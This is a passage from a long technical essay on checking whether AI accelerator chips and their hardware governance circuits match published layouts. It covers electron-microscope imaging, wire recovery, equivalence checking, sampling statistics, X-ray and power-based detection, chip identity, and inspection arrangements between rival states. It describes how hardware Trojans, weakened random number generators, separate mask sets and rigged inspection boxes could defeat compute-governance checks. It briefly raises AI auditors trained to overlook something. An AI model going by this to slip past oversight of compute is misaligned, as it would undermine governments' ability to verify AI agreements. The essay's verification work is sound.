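This could be worth the effort for a governance circuit. Each of Petrie's security blocks relies on a fresh random number to stop old licences from being reused, and Becker and colleagues weakened a random number generator by changing only its doping. If the numbers began to repeat, old licences could work again.

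### Recovering the wiring

An attacker who reroutes a wire leaves all the cells in place, so a scan of the transistor layer can miss the change. Asadi claims that such a scan detects every kind of Trojan except those that make a chip wear out early, but bases this on a public collection of test Trojans that all change the transistors or the first metal layer. To find a change in a higher metal layer, the inspector has to delayer the chip from the front.

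Software marks the metal lines in the images of each layer, stacks the layers by matching reference points, and follows the lines from one layer to the next through the vias. It may mistakenly join two neighbouring lines that don't touch, or break a continuous line. These errors are especially harmful because they change the circuit that the software recovers.

Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) report the best results so far in *SAMSEM*. They adapted an image-recognition model from Meta to chip images, and gave correct connections more weight than correct pixels in training. Their images covered 48 metal layers from 14 chips, with feature sizes from about 200 down to 20 nm. The model made 0.72 errors per hundred metal lines on chips it had seen in training, or 0.62 when trained on all 14, and 5.53 on chips it had not seen. The best earlier method they could reproduce made 4.44 errors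 per hundred lines on seen chips and 22.25 on unseen ones.

The signature checker in one of Petrie's blocks has about 9,000 gates and therefore at least 9,000 wires. At these rates, the software would make about 56 mistakes on a familiar type of chip and 500 on an unfamiliar one. A person could check that many against the layout in a few days. An H100 has enough transistors for about 20 billion simple gates, so even the lower rate would produce more than a hundred million mistakes.

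These mistakes are much less serious with a reference layout, because each one appears as another difference to check. Without a reference, a mistake becomes a wrong connection in the recovered circuit and may go unnoticed. Karadağ and colleagues think fully automatic recognition will remain unrealistic, so people will have to correct the results by hand.

They also found the field's results hard to check. Of the 187 papers, 30 came with published tools or data, and the team could reproduce the main results of only seven. Legal restrictions usually keep real chip images from being published, and Gehrmann and colleagues could not release theirs.

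### Checking the layout against the source code

A chip that matches its layout will still contain any flaws in that layout. If the maker has published the source code of the governance circuit, the verifier can check whether the layout implements that code. Engineers call this a formal equivalence check, and chip companies routinely use it to catch errors in their own design software.

The verifier's software recovers a netlist from the layout by recognising the cells and following the wires, and translates the source code into logic. It then pairs up the storage elements in the two versions, which divides each circuit into pieces of pure logic between storage elements. For each piece, it uses a satisfiability solver, the kind of program that breaks logic locks, to search for an input on which the two versions disagree. If the solver proves that no such input exists for any piece, and both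 versions start in the same state, they will always behave alike.

Take the two-gate licence circuit again, with the source code:

y = (a AND b) OR c

The design software may well have built it from different gates, for instance:

y = (a NAND b) NAND (NOT c)

The source code and the layout look quite different but give the same output for all eight inputs, so the solver finds no disagreement. If someone replaces the first NAND gate with an AND gate, the solver can find the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, for which the source code gives 1 and the layout gives 0.

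The check covers every possible input, which testing cannot, so it would also expose a trigger that reacts to one particular 64-bit value. But it covers only digital behaviour, and a circuit like A2, which relies on the charge in a capacitor, can't be properly described as logic gates. The software should report such a circuit as an unrecognised cell, and the verifier must investigate every such report.

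The proof also has to finish. *RTLREX* (2026) criticises an earlier program for reporting two circuits as equal if it runs out of time before finding a difference, which doesn't prove that they are equal. It also notes that circuits with many multiplications are hard to check for equivalence by ordinary methods. AI accelerators mostly multiply, and many signature schemes multiply large numbers too. A designer who wants outsiders to repeat the proof can make it easier by keeping the published code and the layout divided into the same small blocks.

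Test wiring also complicates inspection. If a design house adds scan chains after the maker has released the source code, the layout will contain logic that the code does not. The maker would have to publish those additions, and the verifier would have to check separately what the circuit does in test mode.

Finally, the check assumes that each cell performs the function listed in the library. Flashbots therefore wants an open process design kit alongside the layout, but the most advanced open kit the essay mentions is for 130 nm. Without an open kit, a verifier could image a few good examples of each cell type and work out its function from the transistors. This is manageable because a library typically has only hundreds of types.

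### Imaging time for an accelerator

Suppose an inspector wants to image an 800 mm² die, about the size of the H100's, with pixels 5 nm wide. Each pixel covers 25 nm², so one layer has:

800 × 10¹² / 25 = 3.2 × 10¹³ pixels

At 10 million pixels a second, one beam would take about 37 days to image one layer of the full chip. An instrument with 91 such beams would take about 10 hours. A governance circuit of 1 mm² has only 4 × 10¹⁰ pixels per layer, which one beam could image in 67 minutes.

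Those speeds are assumptions, and published experience is slower. The fastest setting in Asadi's table of imaging times is one microsecond per pixel, or a million pixels a second. Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours for 0.962 mm² at 28 nm, about 37 hours per square millimetre. The table below also gives times for 16 layers, one of transistors and 15 of wiring, which is roughly what to expect on a modern accelerator:

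| Speed | 800 mm², one layer | 800 mm², 16 layers | 1 mm², one layer | 1 mm², 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 beams, 10 million pixels a second each (assumed) | 10 hours | 6.5 days | 44 seconds | 12 minutes |
| One beam, 10 million pixels a second (assumed) | 37 days | 1.6 years | 67 minutes | 18 hours |
| One beam, 1 million pixels a second (Asadi) | 1 year | 16 years | 11 hours | 7 days |
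| Pace of the 28 nm scan (Puschner and colleagues) | 3.4 years | 55 years | 37 hours | 25 days |

The upper wires are coarse, so the inspector could save time by using larger pixels there. Other factors would increase the imaging time. In Asadi's table, an image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels takes six seconds at the fastest setting, although the exposure alone should take just over four. Overlapping the images by 10 per cent in both directions adds nearly a quarter to their number. Pixels of 5 nm may also be too coarse for the finest wires on a current accelerator, which would be only a few pixels wide. Halving the pixel size would quadruple all the times.

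*Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering* (Botero, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes multi-beam electron microscopes as scarce and several times more expensive than ordinary ones, but able to yield what could be petabytes of images in a day. At one byte per pixel, even one petabyte a day would be about 13 times the speed assumed for 91 beams. The petabyte figure was a passing remark, not a measurement, so it would be unwise to plan around it.

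A state could also buy more microscopes. With 16 microscopes and at least 16 accelerators to destroy, a laboratory could image all the layers in parallel in about a year at Asadi's speed. Gehrmann and colleagues estimate that preparing and imaging a chip much smaller than an H100 can take weeks to months.

People would then have to check the false alarms. At 28 nm, Puschner and colleagues had about one for every 4,100 cells. At that rate, a circuit of 9,000 gates would produce about two, and a die with 20 billion gates would produce nearly five million. Checking five million at ten seconds each would take one person seven or eight working years. The actual rate might be lower, because much of an accelerator is regular memory, or higher, because smaller cells are harder to tell apart.

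### The most advanced chips inspected so far

The Bochum experiment remains the most advanced well-documented comparison of all the logic cells on a chip with its layout. Its most advanced chip was made at 28 nm, a process that went into production around 2010. The area inspected on that chip was less than 1 mm², and the wiring was not checked. Accelerators on TSMC's 5 nm generation are several process generations newer.

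Research on recovering wiring has gone a little further. Gehrmann and colleagues' images include a chip with features of about 20 nm, but they tested their software only on selected images, not a whole chip. Karadağ and colleagues found 40 papers that covered opening and imaging chips and named a process node. Most covered nodes from 180 to 28 nm, four covered 22 nm or below, and none covered the newest type of transistor, in which the gate surrounds the channel. Intel's 18A process uses that type.

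IARPA, which led much of the research on split manufacturing, also set up a programme called RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics) to speed up the imaging of advanced chips. This suggests that the agency considered the published methods too slow. But RAVEN's aims don't establish what its instruments can do, so they are no reason to move the demonstrated limit beyond 28 nm. Karadağ and colleagues point out that the high cost of the equipment concentrates its practical use in national security, so government laboratories may well be ahead of the published research. A verifier without such a laboratory can't count on having anything better than the published methods.

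X-rays might eventually make it possible to inspect chips without destroying them. Dorschel and colleagues note that detailed X-ray imaging so far requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, and few states have one available for checking chips.

### Electron microscopy for an outsider

Of the methods covered so far, electron microscopy gives a verifier by far the best evidence that a chip matches its layout. It can reveal an added circuit of a few gates, most swapped cells and, with delayering, a rerouted wire. As with infrared inspection, a state can inspect chips itself, and a second state can repeat the inspection on other samples.

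The method directly tests only the chips it destroys. Whether the result applies to the accelerators in a data centre depends on how the verifier chose the sample chips and how those chips are related to the rest.

Electron-microscope inspection also needs a reference to compare the images with. Comparing several chips with each other would miss a Trojan that is in all of them, as Flashbots points out. For the reference, Botero and colleagues accept either a trusted layout or a chip that someone has already verified by recovering its whole circuit. An outsider starts with neither and has to persuade the maker to provide the layout.

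A dishonest maker would have trouble faking the layout of a published circuit. A clean layout would not match the images of a chip with a backdoor, and a layout that included the backdoor would fail the equivalence check against the source code. This holds only if the verifier completes both checks and independently works out what each cell does. The rest of the accelerator has no published source code, so the checks would not catch a hidden bypass there that appeared in both the chip and its layout.

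The maker may not have to reveal the full design. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the data set from the Bochum experiment, gives only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label for its type, which was enough to find 37 of the 40 changes. A maker could release a similar map of an accelerator without disclosing its wiring or what its cells do. The verifier could then check whether the foundry had put the right cells in the right places without learning what the circuit computes.

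In principle, a verifier without the layout could recover the governance circuit's netlist from the images and check it directly against the published source code. That would require nearly perfect images of every layer, and the verifier would first have to find the circuit on the die. This may be possible for a small circuit, since Karadağ and colleagues suggest that some imaging errors might be easier to correct in the netlist than in the images. The method would not be enough to answer a question like China's about the H20, because inspectors would have to recover tens of billions of gates without a layout and then work out what they all do.

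The method is much more practical for a separate governance chip on an older process. At the pace of the Bochum experiment, one microscope could image the transistor layer of a 10 mm² chip made at 28 nm in about 16 days. If the designer had excluded the look-alike cells and published the layout, the inspector would have a complete reference and no known pair of cells that look the same.

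## From inspected samples to the chips in use

An electron microscope can show a verifier what an accelerator contained, but the inspection destroys it. The verifier also needs to know about the thousands of uninspected accelerators in the data centre. How much the destroyed sample reveals about them depends on where in production someone could have made a change.

### Where chips can start to differ

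If someone altered the shared mask set, every chip printed from it contains the change, so inspecting one sample is enough, provided the inspection can detect the change.

A foundry may also use a second mask set for part of the production, sometimes for ordinary reasons such as a bug fix or a second production line. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) considers an insider who uses a separate mask to put a Trojan in only a small subset of the chips. Anyone who tests a few chips will then probably see only clean ones. The insider doesn't need to record which chips have the Trojan, because a later attack could automatically use all the chips that have it. To tell a bug fix from a Trojan, the verifier would need the maker to disclose the layout of every version.

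Someone can alter individual chips after fabrication. Engineers already use focused ion beams to cut and join wires on prototypes, one chip at a time. A packager or distributor can also send an altered chip to one chosen customer. Clean inspection results from a sample provide almost no evidence about a chip targeted in this way.

### How many samples

Suppose a fraction f of the chips contain a change, and the inspection misses an altered chip with probability q. A randomly chosen sample then exposes the change with probability f(1 − q). All n samples fail to expose it with probability (1 − f(1 − q))^n, so the chance of catching at least one altered chip is:

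1 − (1 − f(1 − q))^n

For small f, a 95 per cent chance takes about 3 / (f(1 − q)) samples. Nvidia doesn't publish list prices, so the costs below assume $40,000 per accelerator:

| Share of chips altered | Altered chips the inspection misses | Samples for a 95 per cent chance | Cost of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Half | 5 | $0.2 million |
| 10 per cent | None | 29 | $1.2 million |
| 10 per cent | Half | 59 | $2.4 million |
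| 1 per cent | None | 299 | $12 million |
| 1 per cent | Half | 598 | $24 million |
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent | 2,995 | $120 million |
| 0.1 per cent | None | 2,995 | $120 million |
| Any | All | No number is enough | – |

For an owner of 100,000 accelerators, 299 samples are 0.3 per cent of the stock. An owner of 1,000 would have to destroy about a quarter of them (about 258 rather than 299, because the formula slightly overstates the number when the samples are a large part of the stock). Laboratory time may limit inspection more than the loss of chips does. At the pace of the Bochum team's 28 nm scan, one microscope would need about 15 months to image a single layer of a 1 mm² governance circuit in 299 chips.

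Even if all 299 samples are clean, the data centre may still contain altered chips. The verifier has learned only that it would probably have found one if they made up at least 1 per cent of the chips there.

The share of altered chips that a verifier needs to be able to detect depends on what it is worried about. Suppose a company with 100,000 accelerators wants to hide a training run on 5,000 of them, or 5 per cent, by disabling their governance circuits. A sample of 59 chips would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these if the inspection misses nothing. A government worried about spying may care about a single altered chip, and a sample of 299 has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including one particular chip out of 100,000.

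A lower chance of detection may still be enough to deter an attacker. Flashbots suggests weighing what an attacker would gain against what it would lose if caught. If 1 per cent of the chips are altered, 69 samples give an even chance of catching one. At those odds, the attack is not worthwhile for anyone who would lose more by being caught than they would gain by succeeding. That is more likely to be true of a large foundry than of a state's intelligence service.

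The formula also assumes that the inspection's misses are independent. Dust hides different cells on different chips, so a second sample helps. But a swap between two cells that look alike is equally hard to see on every chip, so q is 1 for that swap and more samples don't help. An average miss rate therefore doesn't predict the chance of catching a particular attack. If the inspection always caught half of the possible Trojans and never caught the other half, the verifier would have at most a 50 per cent chance of catching a Trojan picked at random, and no chance of catching an attacker who knew which half the inspection missed.

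A verifier can measure q by mixing chips with known changes into the sample. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, workshop notes on Flashbots' forum, proposes planting such chips to catch lazy inspectors. The maker would have to produce them, which would be expensive for an accelerator. Giving the inspectors altered layout files, as Puschner and colleagues did, is a cheaper way to run much the same test.

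### Choosing the samples

The formula works only if the altered chips are as likely to be chosen as the clean ones. A maker that picks the samples, or knows in advance which chips the verifier will pick, can make sure those chips are clean. The workshop notes therefore propose registering every chip in a batch before drawing the samples with a public source of random numbers. A second draw would assign the remaining chips to buyers, so an attacker couldn't direct an altered chip to a particular customer.

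The verifier should draw its samples after delivery, ideally from accelerators already installed in the data centre. If it samples at the foundry, the packager and everyone who handles the chips later can still alter them.

Failed accelerators are a cheaper source of chips to inspect, because the owner has to replace them anyway. They are not a random sample, but they would be good enough for checking a shared mask set.

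Chips from the same wafer are likely to share any change made with a second mask set. This does not affect the chance of detection if the verifier draws each sample independently from the whole stock, but it can greatly reduce that chance if the samples come from a few boxes. If 1 per cent of the wafers are altered and the verifier destroys ten chips from each of 30 wafers, its chance of finding an altered one is 26 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for 300 chips drawn independently.

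Inspectors may also need fewer samples if the altered chips are clustered by wafer or lot. About 60 dies the size of the H100's fit on a wafer. If 50 of them work, 100,000 accelerators come from 2,000 wafers. One sample from each wafer would catch any change that affects a whole wafer, at a cost of $80 million. Foundries usually process wafers in lots of up to 25, so 2,000 wafers would make 80 full lots. If the insider altered whole lots, one sample from each lot would be enough, at a cost of $3.2 million.

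An insider might avoid such groups by using the altered mask for only a few positions on each wafer. This is possible in principle because a lithography machine prints a die this large one exposure at a time. The verifier would then have to go back to using the numbers in the table.

The verifier also needs to know which wafer each chip came from. Makers often store the lot and wafer numbers in the chip, but a dishonest maker could store false ones. False numbers would do little harm if the verifier picked chips at random within each labelled group, because such a sample is no worse than an ordinary random one when the groups are of equal size.

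Shared records of this kind are still at an early stage. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) describes a January workshop at NIST, the US standards agency. The companies there were willing to agree on common standards but reluctant to reveal proprietary data, and they had no consensus on who should pay. They also said that packages combining dies from several suppliers were a growing problem, because a buyer has to trace every die. As of May, NIST planned to start a prototype within a couple of months.

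### X-ray imaging

Affordable sampling is unlikely to catch a single altered chip, so the verifier also needs a way to check every chip. Infrared imaging can do this, but it only shows large changes. High-energy X-rays pass through metal as well as silicon, so they can show the wiring in three dimensions without removing any layers.

Ptychography is the sharpest X-ray method. A narrow beam moves across the chip in overlapping steps, and a detector records how the X-rays scatter at each position. Software searches for an image that would produce all these patterns. The overlaps provide enough information to recover details smaller than the beam's width. Repeating the scan from many angles produces a three-dimensional image.

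Ordinary tomography rotates the sample about an axis at right angles to the beam. This works badly for a flat chip, because in some positions the beam has to pass through it lengthwise. Laminography tilts the axis so that the beam always crosses the chip at the same angle. According to *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023), a typical scan uses a few thousand viewing angles, with several hundred beam positions at each.

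*LamNI* describes an instrument that combines the two methods. On a chip made at 16 nm, it achieved a resolution of 18.9 nm over a square about 0.05 mm on a side. Aidukas and colleagues reported 4 nm in 2024, on a small sample of a commercial 7 nm chip. An inspector would need that kind of resolution for the most advanced chips, because the finest wires in a 2 nm process are only about 10 nm wide, based on the 20 nm spacing that Flashbots gives.

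Nanoscale X-ray imaging is slow. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) reports a scan at Argonne National Laboratory that covered 25.1 by 93.2 micrometres of a 16 nm chip, to a depth of 3.92 micrometres. The scan took 12.51 hours, a rate of about 730 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, scanning a 1 mm² governance circuit to the same depth would take about seven months, and scanning the H100's main die would take about 500 years.

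The 2023 laminography paper reports a faster method, which uses a neural network to cut reconstruction time by a factor of up to 9.57. If the whole Argonne process sped up by the same factor, inspecting the governance circuit would take about three weeks. That might be acceptable for a few samples, but not for every accelerator in a data centre.

Better resolution makes the scan even slower. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* explains that the number of X-ray photons needed rises with the fourth power of the improvement in resolution, so showing details half the size takes 16 times as many. This is why most of the published work comes from synchrotrons, which produce extremely bright X-rays.

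Laboratory instruments have much lower resolution. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) demonstrates a laboratory method that can image 160 nm features on a chip, and puts the resolution of commercial tools at 300 nm to 1 micrometre. At these resolutions, laboratory instruments can't show an accelerator's gates or fine wires, but they may be able to show the much coarser wiring in the package, where a packager might have added a connection that bypasses a separate governance chip.

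An accelerator may well not survive the finer kind of scan, either. The sample in *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* was a bare circuit 2 mm wide and 0.2 mm thick, glued to a plastic disc. An accelerator's main die is far larger and sits on an interposer beside its memory, so an inspector might have to remove the die before scanning it. Intense X-rays can also damage transistors. The method is non-destructive in that it leaves the layers in place, but the accelerator may not work afterwards.

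### Electrical fingerprints

It is much faster to measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it runs a fixed task. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) notes that most emissions-based methods need a clean chip or labelled examples for comparison, and that buyers in today's supply chains rarely have either.

Destructive inspection can provide a reference for checking the chips in use. The verifier first measures every accelerator, then destroys a random sample to inspect it. If the destroyed chips match the layout, their stored measurements show what a clean chip looks like, and the verifier can compare the remaining chips' measurements with theirs.

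The measurements can also improve the sampling. If they fall into two distinct groups, the verifier should examine some chips from each group under the microscope. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* applies a related idea to images of the magnetic field above a running chip. A neural network sorts the images without labels showing which chips are clean. This suits a Trojan that is in only some of the chips, because if every chip had the same Trojan, none would stand out.

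Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, describe a recent experiment with power readings. They recorded a small microcontroller's power use 2,000 times as it encrypted data with its normal firmware, and trained a neural network on these recordings alone. The network then scored new recordings by how unusual they looked. For comparison, the team made firmware with four malicious changes:

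- extra computation whenever the first byte of the input had a certain value
- a hidden command that revealed a secret
- a flipped bit in the encrypted output
- a delay after each encryption

The hidden command served as a control because the test never used it, so it could not be expected to show up in the power readings. A dormant Trojan in an accelerator would be similarly hard to detect. Thummala and colleagues also exclude changes whose effect is smaller than the measurement noise and changes that activate only under conditions the test doesn't reproduce.

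The experiment tested only firmware changes, so it doesn't measure how small a change to the silicon the method could detect. Going by Becker and colleagues' estimate, ordinary variation between chips could hide a Trojan on an H100 that is 200 times the size of one of Petrie's security blocks. An inspector could detect smaller Trojans by running only the governance circuit, if the chip allows it.

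False alarms would also be expensive. Thummala and colleagues aim for a false alarm rate of 1 to 5 per cent, with a closer examination of every chip that fails. At that rate, 1,000 to 5,000 of every 100,000 clean accelerators would fail. Destroying those chips would cost $40 million to $200 million, so the verifier would probably repeat the measurement first and open only a sample of the chips that failed again.

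The reference also goes out of date, because a new firmware version or clock setting can change the power readings enough to require retraining. Accelerators receive regular firmware updates, so the verifier would need to keep records of a few inspected chips running a fixed test program, and the owner would have to be willing to reload that program for each check. The US Department of Commerce has signed a letter of intent to give OBSIDIA Semiconductors up to $34 million for research on non-invasive ways to identify malicious components, but it has not yet made a final award.

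### Records made during fabrication

A foundry can photograph each layer before the next one covers it. At the NIST workshop in January 2026, Effendi Leobandung of IBM described a non-destructive method that uses data from the production line to detect tampering. The official summary of the session, *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), gives no detection rates.

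A patent application from IBM, *Inspection and Identification to Enable Secure Chip Processing* (Leobandung and Haensch, 2020), describes how such a system could work. After each major patterning step, a microscope scans every die on the wafer and compares it with the original design. An outside party controls the microscope, and only that party can use it to inspect the dies. If the pattern is wrong, the foundry removes the wafer.

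A second machine marks each die to show that it has been through the inspection. It damages some randomly chosen bits in a small memory, for instance with an electron beam, and can repeat this at several layers. The damage is invisible during production, but an electrical test of the finished chip finds the faulty bits, and their positions identify the chip. A chip that bypassed the inspection would lack the right pattern of faults.

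This would give a verifier evidence about every unit, including its wiring, without destroying any. It might also help detect altered doping, because the foundry uses a patterned coating to control where the dopants go, and a microscope could photograph that coating before the foundry removes it. The application doesn't discuss this use, and it reports no measurements of how well any part of the system works.

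Speed is again a problem. At the speed assumed earlier, an instrument with 91 beams would need 10 hours to scan one layer of a large die. A wafer of 60 dies would take 25 days per layer, far too long for a production line. Scanning only a 1 mm² governance circuit on each die would take about 44 minutes for each layer of the wafer. This is more realistic but leaves the rest of the chip unchecked.

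*ML-Enabled Assured Microelectronics Manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021), a patent application from the University of Southern California, proposes using images that the foundry already takes to check the dimensions of chip features. Software would combine these images into a picture of each layer, correct for deliberate distortions in the masks, and compare the result with the layout to catch swapped or added masks. But routine measurements don't cover the whole chip, and in some versions of the proposal a neural network fills in the missing regions. The network's output there is only a prediction and would probably look like a normal circuit, so a Trojan in an unmeasured area would go unnoticed.

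Both proposals depend on genuine images. If the foundry controls the microscope, an insider could supply pictures of a clean wafer. An outside operator reduces this risk but would need access to the production line and the full layout. The images also can't show what happens to a chip after it leaves the line.

### Keeping an accepted chip identifiable

After a chip passes inspection, the verifier needs to be able to recognise it later, or someone could swap it for another. A secret key inside the chip is a better identifier than a serial number, which anyone can copy. The verifier sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the verifier checks the signature.

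This assumes that no one else has the key. Manufacturers often create keys outside the chip and write them in, and Flashbots points out that the manufacturer could keep a copy. The manufacturer could then put the same key in an altered chip. The chip can instead create its own key with a random number generator, preferably after the verifier has received the chip. The verifier then has to trust that nobody can read the stored key, and also trust the generator, which an attacker could weaken by changing its doping. Flashbots warns that fuses, a common way of storing keys, are relatively large and can be hard to protect from a physical attack.

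Another option is a physically unclonable function, or PUF, a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. One type sends signals down two paths of the same design and records which arrives first. The result depends on the paths' exact dimensions, which the foundry can't control. The World Economic Forum's *Can computer chip ‘fingerprints’ help fight counterfeiting?* (2015) describes a version for product tags that runs 128 such races for each challenge. The tag reader compares the answer with a stored one and accepts the tag if at least 96 bits match, to allow for some noise. If each bit were an independent coin toss, a fake would pass about once in 150 million tries.

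Memory can serve the same purpose, because many memory cells tend to start up with the same value each time. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips for Traceability*, the co-founder of a company that sells such PUFs compares them to human fingerprints. The comparison holds only if the circuit is genuine. A hostile foundry could replace it with one that calculates its answers from a formula, then make as many copies as it liked. The verifier should therefore also check the PUF in the samples it destroys.

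An impostor could defeat even a perfect key or PUF by passing each challenge to the real chip in another building and returning its answer. The verifier can make this harder by testing on site, with the accelerator disconnected from any network, or by setting a very short time limit. Even a correct answer from the real chip doesn't show that the chip is unchanged, because someone could have cut a wire elsewhere on the die without affecting the key.

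Physical seals can help with that. After the inspection, the verifier could seal the package, or the server that holds it, and check the seal on later visits. This assumes that nobody can open the seal and restore it, or make a convincing copy. Some PUFs are supposed to act as a seal for the whole chip, because drilling into it would change their output. That claim needs testing for each design.

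Seals can also interfere with inspection. A protective mesh or a layer of epoxy over the back of the chip blocks infrared light, so the verifier has to add it after taking the infrared image. Flashbots notes that a second inspector can then check only that the protection is intact and has to trust the first inspector's account of the chip underneath. It suggests sending some randomly chosen chips to the second inspector before anyone covers them.

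The destroyed samples have a similar identification problem. A chip can't sign anything after an inspector has taken it apart, so the images alone don't prove which chip they show. A dishonest inspector could photograph an altered chip from elsewhere and blame the manufacturer. The workshop notes suggest using a watermark that survives part of the process or doing the analysis in public, as some places do with vote recounts. Neither idea has been worked out in detail.

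For chips in use, Flashbots proposes sending challenges every few minutes or hours. If an attacker needed several hours to extract the key, the chip would miss at least one challenge. Network faults would also cause missed answers, so the verifier would need to set how many it tolerates. Flashbots also suggests inspecting a new random sample every few months, because someone may have altered a chip since the last inspection.

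## Inspection arrangements between parties that distrust each other

Even with fairly drawn samples and enough microscopes, a verifier needs the accelerator's layout to compare with the images of the chip. The layout is one of its maker's most valuable files, and the verifier may be a rival state, so before any inspection the two sides have to agree who may see the file, where, and how much of it.

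### What a layout gives away

The layout shows every gate and wire, so a rival with the file could work out the whole design. It also contains the foundry's drawings of its standard cells, which come from the confidential process design kit. The maker normally has no right to release those drawings, so even a maker willing to expose its own work needs the foundry's consent.

Inspection exposes the same secrets as handing over the layout file, because sharp images of every layer amount to a rough copy of the layout. A state that has bought accelerators can already take them apart without permission. Handing over the file may therefore harm the maker less than it first appears, though it would still save a rival years of imaging and correcting mistakes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues take a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper. They cite reports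 that thieves already have many of the secrets behind leading AI chips, and add that disclosure could give customers more confidence in a chip's security. These arguments may not persuade a company if the design of its next product hasn't been stolen.

### Comparing chips without handing over the file

The smallest concession is for the maker to publish only the governance circuit, a tiny part of its design, and for the foundry to reveal only the cells that circuit uses. The verifier can then read the circuit's source code, check the layout against it and image that area of the chip. The rest of the chip, including any path around the circuit, remains unchecked.

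Another option is to compare the whole chip with its layout in a closed room on neutral premises. Baker and colleagues propose a division of control for checking AI workloads that would also suit this inspection. The verifier supplies and guards the computers, so it knows what they run. The other side controls the walls, the cables and the people who leave, and may shield the room to block radio signals.

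The verifier could also rerun the software that turned the source code into the layout, using the room to check whether it produces the same layout. Baker and colleagues warn that these programs may not give the same output twice, and that running them on a modern design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Comparing the chip with its layout in the room can reveal a foundry's changes anywhere on the die, but not a bypass that the maker drew into the layout, unless the maker also brings the source code for the whole accelerator and lets the verifier's experts study it.

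The maker can also commit to a layout without showing it. It cuts the layout into tiles, adds a secret random number to each tile, and publishes a hash of each result. Nobody can work out a tile from its hash, but the maker can no longer change the tile unnoticed. The verifier then picks tiles at random, the maker reveals only those tiles and their random numbers, and an inspector compares the tiles with images of the same places on the chip.

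An H100 divided into tiles 0.1 mm on a side would have about 81,000 tiles. Opening 1 per cent of them would keep 99 per cent of the layout secret, but would have only a 1 per cent chance of finding a change confined to one tile. The method is much better suited to a circuit that repeats across the chip, such as Petrie's security blocks. If the maker had weakened one block in ten, opening 29 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one weakened block.

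The foundry's secrets would leak faster than the maker's. A cell library has only hundreds of cell types, and a single tile holds about a million transistors, or some 250,000 simple gates, so the first tile opened would probably show most of the common types. In an unpublished part of the chip, the inspector also has no source code showing what a tile should do.

### Precedents from nuclear arms control

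Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar conflicts for decades, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews their record. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons, and nearly all states have disclosed the sites of their civilian nuclear plants. The strongest inspection system for each type of treaty has no known major failure. Weaker early systems failed, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. States also built trust in steps. The two superpowers, for instance, allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

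However, most of these inspections involved simple measurements. An inspector can count missiles without seeing their drawings, but needs a chip's layout to check the chip against it. Baker's optimism therefore depends on someone first developing ways to inspect AI hardware that protect its users' secrets.

A closer parallel is the problem of confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead. Inspectors can do this by measuring its radiation, but a full measurement would also reveal how the warhead is built. Arms-control researchers therefore developed the information barrier, a sealed box containing a detector and a small computer. The computer analyses the full measurement, and the box shows only a green or red light.

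The inspector fears that the host has rigged the box to show green, while the host fears that the box will store or transmit the measurement. The two sides usually agree on a design, build the box jointly or in several copies, and choose at random what happens to each copy. Suppose the host supplies ten boxes and has rigged one. If the inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other nine apart, there is a nine in ten chance that the rigged box is among those taken apart. The host keeps the box that took the measurement, because it may hold secrets. British and Norwegian researchers developed an information barrier together as an exercise in this kind of cooperation.

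This works only if the inspector can recognise a rigged box, and the box's electronics are open to the same doubts as an accelerator's. According to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal custom chips.

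Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University tried to avoid the problem by using old parts. They built a radiation-measuring device around the 6502, a 1975 processor also used in the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope, so an inspector can check them all. Nobody making these chips could have known that one would later be used to examine warheads, so it would have been hard to sabotage them in advance. A cheat might still pass off new copies as old stock, so someone has to check samples.

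A governance die made today in an old process would be easier to inspect than a modern chip, but the foundry would know exactly what it was for.

An information barrier would compare images of a chip with its secret layout and report only whether they matched. A single pass-or-fail result is impractical because a whole H100 could produce millions of false alarms, and somebody would have to look at each one, revealing a little more of the layout each time. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI agents as auditors because an operator can wipe an agent's memory afterwards. Both sides would then need to be sure that nobody had trained the agent to overlook something.

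### The Oxford, RAND and MIRI proposals

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) find in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford paper, that no single technique gives enough protection. They propose several layers of checks, scaled to the chip's importance and concentrated on the products and production steps where an attack would do the most harm. Neutral bodies would carry out the checks, and companies would share data with them using methods that protect trade secrets.

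Grading makes sense because thorough inspection is scarce. Thummala and colleagues want to ration it similarly among individual units, with a quick automatic check for most devices, a closer look at a few and full forensic work on fewer still. But it is easy to misjudge which chips matter. Thummala and colleagues point to small controllers inside drones, which typically get little forensic scrutiny even though they control functions that affect safety. AI accelerators would surely be in the top grade, but nobody has publicly shown that the most thorough checks work on a chip that large and dense.

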